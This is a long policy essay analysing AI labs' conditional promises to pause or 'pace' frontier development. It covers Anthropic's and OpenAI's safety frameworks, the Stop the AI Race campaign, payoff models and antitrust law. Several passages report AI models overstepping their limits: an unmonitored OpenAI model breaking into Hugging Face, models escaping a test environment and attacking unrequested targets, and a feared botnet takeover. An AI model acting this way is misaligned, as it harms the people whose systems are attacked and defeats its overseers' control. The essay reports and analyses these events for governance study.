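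Critics answer that a promise to hold back does not restrain a lab in a race if the promise lapses when rivals race. A lab loses little by holding back when it is far ahead or when its rivals are all being careful too. The old promise mattered because it also applied when the lab had a lot to lose. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi asked, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" He reported that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded such commitments were worthless.

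A member of Anthropic's board described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor. Fearon's idea of tied hands works the same way, but Anthropic removed the constraint by rewriting its policy before reaching the highest thresholds. Under the current rules, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and its board approves them after consulting the Trust, so the company could rewrite the appendix too. A rival deciding whether to slow down therefore has to give the new promises less weight as well.

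*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse, but favoured an honest policy over a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. Honesty matters in an assurance game because rivals who slow down in response to a false promise will be exposed when it fails and harder to persuade next time. But Anthropic could also have been honest by making a smaller, unconditional promise, such as a three-month pause at a given threshold.

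Amodei defended Anthropic's wider strategy in November 2026 as a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the rest. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that those companies then become much more interested in it. The policy's history gives him some support, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, as Anthropic pointed out in February. But they imitated a promise that applied in nearly all circumstances. If example works as strongly as Amodei believes, rivals may also copy Anthropic's decision to replace that promise with a conditional one.

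Amodei also wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". This goes further than the company's policy because he attached no condition about rivals. The two positions are compatible if he meant a danger that no developer could avoid, since nobody would then gain by building AI first. The policy covers the harder case, in which a careful company might build AI safely where a careless one might not.

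### OpenAI rewrites its rules

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023. Constantin (2026) gives two causes in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had found that its forthcoming Astra model might have Critical capability in cybersecurity, and during testing an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the unreleased model because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

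Both causes lay inside OpenAI. The first new requirement is a monitoring system for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on any model at least as capable as OpenAI's earlier Sol model. The system checks all of a model's output and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing power needed, so the same work on the same chips would take about 20% longer. The requirement applies whatever OpenAI's rivals do, which makes it a unilateral step, though a much smaller one than a pause.

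OpenAI kept using the old framework during the rewrite. On 1 September it applied the framework to designate Astra as its first model with Critical capability in cybersecurity, according to *Path to Astra*. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework to codify this requirement.

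The change makes OpenAI's rules more relevant to the pace of development, because they would apply while a model is in training as well as before its release. Rules that can delay training are more burdensome than rules about releases, so if the adjustment clause stays in the rewritten version, a careless rival would give OpenAI a stronger reason to use it.

OpenAI's leadership would still make the judgment, and there is some doubt about who would advise it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

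According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic wrote in a roadmap of 19 October 2026 that policies to stop the release of dangerous models might also need to address the pace of development, and it planned to produce a policy framework on this by 15 January 2027. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, roadmap goals are public targets on which Anthropic grades itself, and it can miss them without breaking a commitment.

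## The Stop the AI Race campaign asks for a public commitment

OpenAI's and Anthropic's written policies leave each company to judge whether its rivals have been careful enough. Stop the AI Race, a protest campaign organised by Michaël Trazzi, asks for a simpler commitment, a public promise from the head of every major lab to stop if all the others stop. The campaign has built much of its case on the leaders' own words, which makes it the clearest example of pause advocates using their conditional remarks.

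### From a hunger strike to City Hall

The campaign's demand dates from September 2025. Guido Reichstadter, the founder of Stop AI, was on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and had delivered a letter asking Amodei to immediately halt frontier development. Trazzi, a 29-year-old former AI safety researcher, began a second hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters, and Denys Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam to join him. In a statement titled *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi called on the lab's managers and employees to do everything they could to stop the race.

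He asked for less than Reichstadter did. He wanted Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Gadget Review's *Protesters Target Anthropic and Google DeepMind* described this as a commitment to stop releasing new models, which would be much weaker, since a lab can keep training models it doesn't release.

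In January 2026 Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause that every other company was prepared to join. The campaign called this a first step and took the demand to three more chief executives. On 21 March about 200 people marched past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. A second march, first announced for 27 June, took place on 11 July. Thirteen groups were due to take part, and some reports put attendance at about 200 and others at about 400.

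The third march, on 17 September, went to City Hall. Trazzi's group called it at short notice after Amodei and Altman spoke in favour of government intervention to slow AI down. Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, noted that it also followed OpenAI's decision to postpone its stock market listing. The march fell on the last day of Dreamforce, a large technology conference, and drew about two dozen people, according to Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.

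| Protest | Whom the campaign asked | For what | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Hassabis | A public statement that DeepMind would halt frontier development | All other major AI companies agree to do so |
| 21 March 2026 | Altman, Amodei and Musk | A public commitment to stop developing frontier models | Every other lab in the world credibly does the same, with independent auditors |
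| 11 July 2026 | Hassabis, Amodei and Altman | A public commitment to pause frontier development | Every other major lab credibly does the same |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors | An AI emergency declaration and an enforced pause in the city | None |

In the 2025 version, DeepMind would stop once the others had agreed to stop. The 2026 versions asked each leader to stop "if every other lab in the world credibly does the same" (Stop The AI Race, 2026). That could mean that the others have made the same promise or that they have stopped. In the second case, every leader could keep the promise and still go on racing while waiting for the rest to stop. A common starting date would solve this, but none of the versions includes one.

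Including auditors improves on the 2025 request, but the campaign left them out of the shorter versions of the demand that it used for the July march.

The September demand instead called for an order from the city, which would bind both OpenAI and Anthropic, so neither would have to trust the other. The order would not bind Google or any Chinese lab, however, and the two companies train their models in data centres outside the city.

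### Why an expectation is not enough

Trazzi argues that a chief executive who "expects" to slow down has not committed to it. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a post in which the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, used that word. The institute wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so too.

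When a company says it expects to stop, it is forecasting its own behaviour. If Anthropic kept going after its rivals had stopped, it could say that circumstances had changed and its forecast had been wrong. If it had promised to stop, it would have broken its word. This difference matters to a rival deciding whether to stop first, because in either case the only penalty for not stopping would be embarrassment, and a broken promise is more embarrassing than a wrong forecast.

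Hassabis's answer is open to the same objection, and it was about what he would advocate, not what Google would do. The campaign seems to have recognised this. In March it treated him as the leader who had already moved towards its position, but by June it was asking him again. In its announcement of the second march, Stop The AI Race (2026) asked him, Amodei and Altman whether they would pause if every other major AI company in the world did.

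A leader who answered yes to that question would still be expressing only conditional willingness. The fuller March demand is closer to a conditional commitment because it calls for a promise and provides for auditors. But it doesn't specify which labs count, what a frontier model is or how long the pause would last, so a leader who made the promise could still dispute those terms when the time came to keep it.

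### Collecting promises one at a time

The campaign tries to remove the labs' doubts about each other one leader at a time. As with an assurance contract, a leader can promise to stop if the others do without first being confident that they will. Each new promise also leaves the other leaders with one less excuse to race. Once Hassabis, Amodei and Altman have all made the promise, Musk can no longer give their ambition as his reason for racing.

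The campaign used Hassabis's answer this way in March, saying it was now the other three's turn. It replied similarly to Amodei's argument about China, saying he could help make coordination possible by promising to stop if others did.

A chief executive's public promise isn't an enforceable contract, though, so each lab still has to estimate how likely every other lab in the world is to keep its word. Even if the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all promised and fully believed one another, doubts about the remaining labs could keep all four racing.

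Some of those remaining labs are Chinese, but the campaign has held its protests in London and San Francisco. Promises from the four leaders could still help, since a Chinese lab or government has little reason to consider a pause while its American rivals refuse one. But the approach can't succeed unless somebody also campaigns for the commitment in China.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, which proposes a pledge by lab employees, faces the same difficulty. It leaves open whether Western researchers would take part if the plan left out the Chinese labs, and how free Chinese researchers would be to join. The plan would begin with a survey asking researchers under what circumstances they would act on their concerns. The answers could identify the obstacles even if the walkout never happened. The plan would also keep early signers secret, which would not suit Trazzi,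 who needs publicity to make it hard for a chief executive to back out.

### What Amodei said about Hassabis

In its announcement of the March protest, the campaign claimed that Amodei told the audience at Davos he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause if coordination were possible. If he said this, it was a stronger offer than any other he made that month.

The panel's record doesn't support it. Neither the World Economic Forum transcript nor the one that Gee (2026) published in *Letters #314/315* contains such an offer, even in the closing minutes. Amodei's last contribution was about AI systems that build other AI systems, and both transcripts attribute the final reply, about preferring slower progress, to Hassabis.

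Amodei also gave interviews in Davos. In his Wall Street Journal interview, which Chiang transcribed in *Read With Me*, he called Hassabis "a great guy" and said he was rooting for him. A woman in the audience asked about the labs' responsibility to countries that AI leaves behind, and whether it might include slowing down. He talked about public health projects and the need to spread economic growth, but did not address slowing down. Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei on the Exponential That's About to Zoom Past Us* (2026) summarises his Bloomberg interview and mentions no offer to Hassabis, though the summary may have omitted one.

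He may have said it somewhere else, but the likeliest origin is his remark on the panel that he was "very confident" he and Hassabis could work out the competition between them. The campaign's version differs from that remark in three ways:

- Amodei's condition was that the United States stop selling chips to China, which is much narrower than coordination becoming possible.
- He was talking about slowing down to Hassabis's timeline of five to ten years. He did not mention a pause.
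- He expressed confidence about a future negotiation and did not offer to begin one.

By the second march, the campaign had changed its account to say that Amodei would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only two in the race. This summarizes his meaning fairly, but the quoted words aren't in either transcript of the panel, and the campaign still didn't mention the chips.

The same announcement also simplified OpenAI's and Anthropic's records. It said that OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing if another lab is closer to AGI, but left out the requirement that the other project share OpenAI's values and take safety seriously. It also said that Anthropic had "quietly" dropped its commitment to pause, but Anthropic published its reasons when it dropped the commitment.

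The mistakes about Amodei may have been honest, but they matter more for this campaign than for most because its method depends on rivals learning accurately what each leader is prepared to do. If Altman believed the March account, he would greatly overestimate Amodei's willingness to pause. The mistakes also matter because Trazzi himself argues that small differences in wording separate a commitment from an expectation.

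### Did the protest change Hassabis's mind?

"Public pressure works," the campaign wrote after Hassabis's answer in January. The order of events is consistent with that claim, since he gave the answer about four months after the hunger strike, on almost exactly the terms Trazzi had asked for.

But Bloomberg's Emily Chang included those terms in her question, and the CERN for AI that Hassabis then described was an old idea of his. Gee also published a transcript of a conversation in Paris in February 2025, seven months before the hunger strike, in which Hassabis hoped for a "CERN for AGI" to take the last few steps and said the world needed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency to monitor risky projects. He already favoured the kind of cooperation that a coordinated pause would need, though he did not offer in Paris to pause.

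Trazzi had chosen a request that Hassabis could accept. During the strike, a critic told him that hunger strikes make a villain of anyone who refuses the demand. Trazzi answered that he hadn't treated Hassabis as a villain, and that the request was reasonable given what Hassabis had already said about AI safety. Choosing such a request was sensible, but it makes Hassabis's later yes to Chang's question weaker evidence that pressure worked. If Hassabis had an 80% chance of saying yes without any protest, and the protest raised it to 90%, the chance that he said yes because of the protest would be only one in nine.

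A better case for the campaign is that it may have influenced Chang's question. Few people had publicly asked lab leaders whether they would stop if everyone else did, and her wording was close to Trazzi's. If she or her producers took the idea from coverage of the hunger strike, the campaign deserves much of the credit for getting Hassabis to answer, even if it didn't change his opinion. Showing that they did would take evidence from Bloomberg, because the similar wording isn't enough.

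### A demand that people can agree with

The condition has helped to attract people who would not join a protest against AI in general. The novelist Robin Sloan, who had been working with language models for about ten years, wrote that he would have stayed away from a march whose message was that AI is bad. This movement won him over because it had "an actual objective" that "could conceivably be met". He also wanted a pause himself, arguing that the models already available could keep businesses and researchers busy for decades, and that a pause would prove that people can still make choices about a powerful technology instead of leaving them to the market.

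Sloan thought the spirit of the demand was clear in the Anthropic Institute's statement, despite what he called a few extra clauses, but Trazzi thinks those clauses are the problem. Their disagreement shows why the demand appeals to moderates and why a company can sound as if it has nearly accepted it.

Another campaign group, PauseAI, has a more demanding aim in its *Theory of Change*: a worldwide halt to frontier development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. The group also blames races between companies and between countries for the lack of a pause. People who accept that explanation can still disagree about whether to put pressure on chief executives or on governments.

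During the hunger strike, some people who shared Trazzi's worries had objected to his approach. One critic wrote that the other companies were extremely unlikely to agree unless the American government told them to, so DeepMind's promise would never take effect. He suggested asking the labs to lobby for a government order to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same. Another commenter argued that if DeepMind could accept the demand without giving anything up, it might well do so, which would be a major publicity win for the pause movement.

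Both were right that a leader would give up nothing by making the promise. It can still produce headlines and make it harder for the leader to oppose a treaty later. But like Hassabis's answer at Davos, it would be weak evidence of sincerity, so it can't do everything the campaign wants.

Requiring every lab to join also lets the least willing one block the pause. Musk was not among the leaders the campaign addressed in July, but xAI would still have been one of the labs that had to stop. If five labs are each 80% likely to join a pause, independently of each other, there is a 33% chance that all five do and a 74% chance that at least four do. A promise that allowed for one holdout would therefore be more than twice as likely to take effect. Rivals would also learn more from it, since the leader making it would be accepting the risk that one competitor kept going. Fewer leaders would agree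 to it because of that risk.

### No leader has made the promise

In July 2026 Trazzi said that the campaign's aim had moved from convincing chief executives towards making voters and politicians care more about the issue. This partly answers the objection about cost. A march can draw attention to the race even if neither Altman nor Amodei makes a promise, and a simple demand helps with that even if no lab ever has to act on it. The organisers expected about half of the July marchers to come from groups with other concerns, such as opposition to data centres. Those marchers had less reason to care about the exact form of a lab's commitment.

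It also makes success harder to measure. Anyone can check whether Amodei has made a promise, but politicians may come to care more about AI for many reasons besides a march. The small turnout in September isn't a good test either, because the organisers arranged the protest within days and held it on a weekday morning.

By early December 2026, none of the four leaders had made the commitment in the form the campaign demanded. Hassabis's plan for a standards body, which *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* also describes, came out three days after the July march and did not promise that Google would join a slowdown. At the end of July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported growing agreement among the people building AI that progress might soon have to slow, but said that no lab could risk slowing down alone. A promise that took effect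 only when every lab stopped would not have required any lab to slow down alone.

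## Summer 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI ask for a way to slow down together

In January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei discussed slowing down in interviews and on a conference stage. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI published on the subject, and by the end of July both were asking the US government to help make a joint slowdown possible.

### Anthropic's conditions

The expectation that Trazzi rejected as too weak comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute published on 4 June. It is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic's models couldn't yet do this, but Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. In one safety research project, Claude agents designed every experiment and closed 97% of the gap between a baseline and the best achievable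 result, whereas two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

Favaro and Clark thought that slowing down would probably be good if it could be made to work. They set these conditions for a meaningful pause:

- Several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agree to stop on the same terms.
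- Each lab can verify that the others have stopped and that nobody is using the pause to get ahead in secret.
- The agreement specifies what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

The first condition is easier to meet than Hassabis's, which required the whole world to take part. But Anthropic expected to slow down only if "other developers at or near the frontier" did so too, and it didn't name those developers, whose number can grow. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that a Chinese model, Kimi K3, had reached frontier-level performance by early August, so its developer would presumably have to join.

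Verification is the hardest part of a joint slowdown. Favaro and Clark pointed out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and uses general-purpose equipment. Cheating is also more tempting if AI is speeding up its own improvement, because a few months of secret work then bring a bigger lead. They cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as an example of successful verification, but warned that such arrangements had taken decades to build.

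Anthropic promised to research verification, hold discussions with governments and other labs, and publish the results. If it privately hoped its condition would never be met, it would have little reason to do this work well. But the promise was small for a company of Anthropic's size, and it didn't include slowing down in the meantime. Favaro and Clark acknowledged that one lab could pause immediately, but thought this would achieve much less, because it would change who was ahead without giving society a way to decide what to do next.

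### What Amodei asked for that month

Amodei's main proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential* was to regulate frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Outside experts would test any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model's release. He expected that much stricter measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, but didn't want to propose them before the evidence supported them. He did not ask for a coordinated pause, and he mentioned the institute's work on recursive self-improvement only in a footnote.

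Amodei's foreign policy is harder to reconcile with a pause that labs in several countries would join on equal terms. He wanted democracies to form a coalition that shared chips among its members and denied them to adversaries. He wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He hoped the whole world would eventually join, but members would have to reject AI-powered repression, so China would probably have to change how it governs first. Under the nuclear treaty that Favaro and Clark cited, the Soviet Union had to give up missiles but could keep one-party rule.

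Rivals could learn from the two publications that Anthropic expected to join a verified slowdown and that its chief executive was putting his effort into safety tests and a lead over China.

### Whether the June call was sincere

In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said of Anthropic's proposal, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." He believed from reading Amodei's essays that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. He gave a slowdown "zero chance" and said that Musk would never agree to one. Anthropic didn't answer the magazine's questions about how its proposed brake would work.

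In his January essay, Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable, which supports Giansiracusa's reading. If a slowdown had no chance, Anthropic risked nothing by asking for one. But the same would be true of a sincere company, so this can't settle whether Anthropic was sincere.

The timing also made people suspicious. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing the week before, and had recently passed OpenAI to become the most valuable AI lab, at $965 billion. Warning that its models might soon build their own successors also advertises how good they are. But telling future shareholders that it expects to stop developing its most important product if its rivals also stop gives them a reason to pay less for its shares.

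Anthropic's call may have been sincere for commercial reasons as well as for safety, because a freeze that keeps every company in its current position benefits the leader. Its rivals would then have had good reason to dispute the terms, and Farrell found that cheap talk can't fully resolve that kind of conflict.

The Internet Governance Project (2026) objected to the premise instead. It had published research disputing that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI. If that is right, the risk of disaster may be too low for the labs to be in an assurance game, and they may not have the problem that a verified pause is meant to solve.

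### Altman changes his emphasis

On the day of Anthropic's call, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Altman was urging lawmakers to reject a requirement that AI models be approved before release and to fund testing by the Commerce Department instead.

Four days later OpenAI published its own plan, *Built for broad benefit*. Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that an international organisation should eventually coordinate the leading AI projects and be able to slow frontier development when necessary. But the first of OpenAI's three current goals was to build an automated AI researcher, the kind of system that had led Anthropic to ask for a way to slow down. Altman and Pachocki thought AI might be doing a significant share of OpenAI's research by March 2028, and they argued that people would need such systems to make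 enough progress on alignment.

Altman sounded more worried in late July, after OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," he said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best*, so that society had time to prepare for new capabilities. Nolan (2026) reported in *As the AI industry calls for help to "pace" AI development* that Altman had raised the subject himself. On 29 July he told reporters at the Capitol that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. According to Axios, he said it was "in everyone's interest".

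Altman's "may have to" is a weaker signal to rivals than Anthropic's "we expect that we would". He was talking about what growing danger might require, and he didn't say what OpenAI would do if Google or Anthropic slowed. His support for a law matters more, because a law would bind OpenAI even if he later changed his mind. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that he backed legislation to slow AI development. But he had opposed compulsory approvals only eight weeks before, and he didn't propose a bill of his own.

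Axios reported that his meetings with the administration in Washington were mainly about a preview of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra models. This gave rivals a reason to doubt that OpenAI would slow down soon.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, two weeks after Hassabis proposed his standards body, employees of the leading labs published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Its only request is that the US government support international work on the tools and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and it doesn't call for anyone to slow down now.

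Amodei and Pachocki signed the statement, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies. Altman didn't sign, but he said that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape it and that he agreed with many of its principles. His missing signature therefore makes little difference to what a rival could learn about OpenAI. The absence of xAI matters more, because a lab that needed all its main rivals to slow down would still have had to worry about Musk. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called xAI the only lab conspicuously missing.

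thezvi praised the word "pace" because people could support it without favouring a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that they didn't want one. They wanted the option, as he explained in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, called "pace" a weasel word. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control.

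Both thezvi and Soares have a point. The mild wording brought in senior people from competing labs, but it also made their signatures less informative, because people who wanted to stop within a year could sign alongside people who expected never to use the tools.

### What asking for tools changes

| | Addressed to | Request | What the speaker would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 4 June | Governments, researchers and other labs | Systems for verifying a slowdown | "Expects" to slow if others verifiably do |
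| Altman and Pachocki, 8 June | The general public | An international body that could coordinate a slowdown | Build an automated AI researcher |
| Altman, late July | The White House and Congress | Pacing tools and decisions in government hands | Nothing specific |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July | The US government | Tools for pacing automated AI development | Nothing specific |

At Davos, Hassabis and Amodei described conditions for slowing down that they couldn't meet themselves. The requests made that summer were attempts to get those conditions met. Good tools would make it easier to join a slowdown even if nobody's preferences changed.

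In the first payoff table, a lab that slows while its rival races gets 0, because it finds out too late. Suppose monitoring lets it notice within weeks, start racing again, and get 1.5 instead. Slowing is then worth 4p + 1.5(1 − p), and racing is still worth 2 + p. The lab should slow if the chance that its rival will slow is above one-third, compared with two-thirds without monitoring. Monitoring also makes cheating less profitable, which could turn a prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game.

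But a lab gives up almost nothing by asking for tools. A lab that intended to race could ask for them too, knowing that governments are slow and that it wouldn't have to use the tools once they existed. The request also gives the labs a new excuse for not slowing down, since they can blame Washington until the tools exist. They could weaken that excuse by doing what they can themselves, such as letting outside inspectors record how much computing power each training run uses. Anthropic made a start by promising to work on verification.

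### Could the labs lawfully agree to slow down?

Anthropic's list of conditions left out compliance with antitrust law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they automatically treat some kinds as illegal, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a court could put a pause in that category because it is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

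The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. If each lab decides for itself to stop, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal pact is the riskiest arrangement. Felstead thinks separate contracts between each lab and the same auditor would be easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products. The features that make a pause trustworthy, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove the labs had an agreement.

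Safety might not be an adequate defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient with AI labs, because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from them. But a lab would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses. A friendly Justice Department couldn't fully protect it, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can bring their own cases.

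The law therefore discourages a slowdown by attaching a legal risk to agreeing on one. In the first payoff table, each lab gets 4 if both slow. If the legal risk lowers that payoff by half a point, a lab must be 80% sure that its rival will slow, instead of 67%. If it lowers the payoff by more than 1 point, a lab does better by racing while its rival slows than by slowing too, and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

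Even a public offer can cause legal trouble if it is detailed. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of inviting its only competitor to collude, because its chief executive had proposed terms for ending a price war on a call with investors. A lab leader who publicly offered to stop training on a given date if three named rivals did the same might face a similar accusation. The law may therefore discourage leaders from going beyond vague expressions of willingness to the precise commitments that would be most useful to their rivals. Altman warned about the appearance of collusion.

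Appealing to the government is much safer, because American courts generally protect companies that jointly ask for a law, even one that would reduce competition. In September, plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's successor SpaceXAI, claiming that an illegal agreement to slow down had reduced the value of AI subscriptions. But they didn't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or any agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

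Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but he also considers it the least likely in the near term. Regulators could more easily publish guidance on safety agreements, and he had earlier suggested in Lawfare that Congress could copy the antitrust exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Amodei was seeking an American antitrust waiver by September, but Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that there was nobody in Europe to ask for one.

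The labs therefore had a good reason to want government help before signing a binding pact, but they didn't need it to take a first step alone or to cooperate on less restrictive measures. OpenAI has promised to develop safety standards with other labs "with or without government support". Competition law doesn't explain why no lab announced a short slowdown of its own and invited the others to follow.

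### "Could just stop"

Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Microsoft's Windows division, objected that the companies "could just stop". The newsletter The AI Daily Brief listed this complaint among the quick reactions to "Pacing the Frontier" and said it had some merit.

The signatories had answered Sinofsky's objection in the statement, where they blamed competitive pressure. One of them, who posts as viemccoy and works at OpenAI, argued that the statement asked the government for something the labs couldn't do on their own. That is true of a pause by all the frontier labs, and a lab in an assurance game can sincerely want one while continuing to race. But the objection still applies to smaller steps. OpenAI had just paused some training without waiting for anyone, so it could evidently slow down somewhat despite the competition.

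### Why China would wait

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait while American labs slowed down. Under the statement, no one had to wait while governments developed the tools, so his question becomes urgent only when someone wants to use them. China would then need its own reasons to slow down, such as fear of losing control of AI, and a way to confirm that the American labs had slowed down too.

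Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a signatory, thought an agreement could begin with just the United States and China, but the statement was addressed to only one of the two governments. President Trump shared Catalini's worry. On 29 July he said that his administration was looking at controls on AI, but that he didn't want them to put the country second to China, which he said had "virtually no controls".

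Kimi K3 made the problem harder because its developer had released the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone could download and modify the model, and a pause in training would not remove the copies people already had.

### Regulatory capture

Critics also suspected the labs of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to protect themselves from competition. Forkast argued that established companies could afford the compulsory tests Amodei wanted more easily than small ones could, and that the industry-led approach it attributed to Altman would leave the labs supervising themselves.

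Amodei's proposal partly addresses this concern by exempting models trained with less computing power than its threshold. That protects a small company with a modest product, but not one trying to catch up with Anthropic. A freeze on frontier training could protect the leaders even more, by stopping challengers before they catch up.

A rule can protect the leading companies and still reduce the danger, so a slowdown isn't necessarily a bad idea just because a lab would profit from it. The terms a lab will accept are better evidence of its motives. It would be hard to accuse a lab of regulatory capture if it supported a limit on its own research computing while letting smaller rivals catch up. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered such terms in June or July.

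## 12 September 2026: four leaders endorse slowing down

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that the labs must slow down, and within nine hours Musk, Altman and Hassabis had each publicly agreed. It was the first time all four had backed a slower pace.

### Amodei's three steps

In January, Amodei had called even a substantial slowdown untenable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Second, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to. He thought a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, using a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

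He also said a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn from them how a dangerous AI might behave. He believed researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, not halting training.

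His plan had three steps, which the labs and governments didn't have to take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
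3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. Constantin reported that its evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. For the second step, Amodei wanted a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. Governments would have to permit the talks but would not need to take part.

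The plan's first step was unilateral, but Anthropic could take it and still train its next model as fast as before. It would give up some privacy by having an evaluator work alongside its staff. The slowdown came in the second and third steps, which depended on other people.

Evaluators can still make a slowdown easier. In the earlier monitoring example, a lab that could quickly detect that a rival was racing needed to be only one-third sure that the rival would slow down, instead of two-thirds. But evaluators inside Anthropic give that advantage to OpenAI. Until OpenAI let evaluators in too, Anthropic would still have to be two-thirds sure that OpenAI would slow down.

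In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubted that the evaluators would achieve much. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors inside banks, and Karpf pointed out that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a good objection if the aim is to make Anthropic behave, but it matters less if the aim is to reassure rivals, who can respond to a published finding by speeding up again. The bigger problem is that Anthropic had made no commitment about its pace, so the evaluators had nothing to verify on that subject.

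### Nine hours

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the times of the four statements.

| Eastern time | Leader | Wording | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Amodei | "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" | How much Anthropic would slow, and when |
| About 11 a.m. | Musk | "Dario is right" | Anything xAI would do |
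| 12:30 p.m. | Altman | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Any change in OpenAI's speed |
| 7 p.m. | Hassabis | The essay "points towards the right path forward" | Evaluators at Google, and Google's speed |

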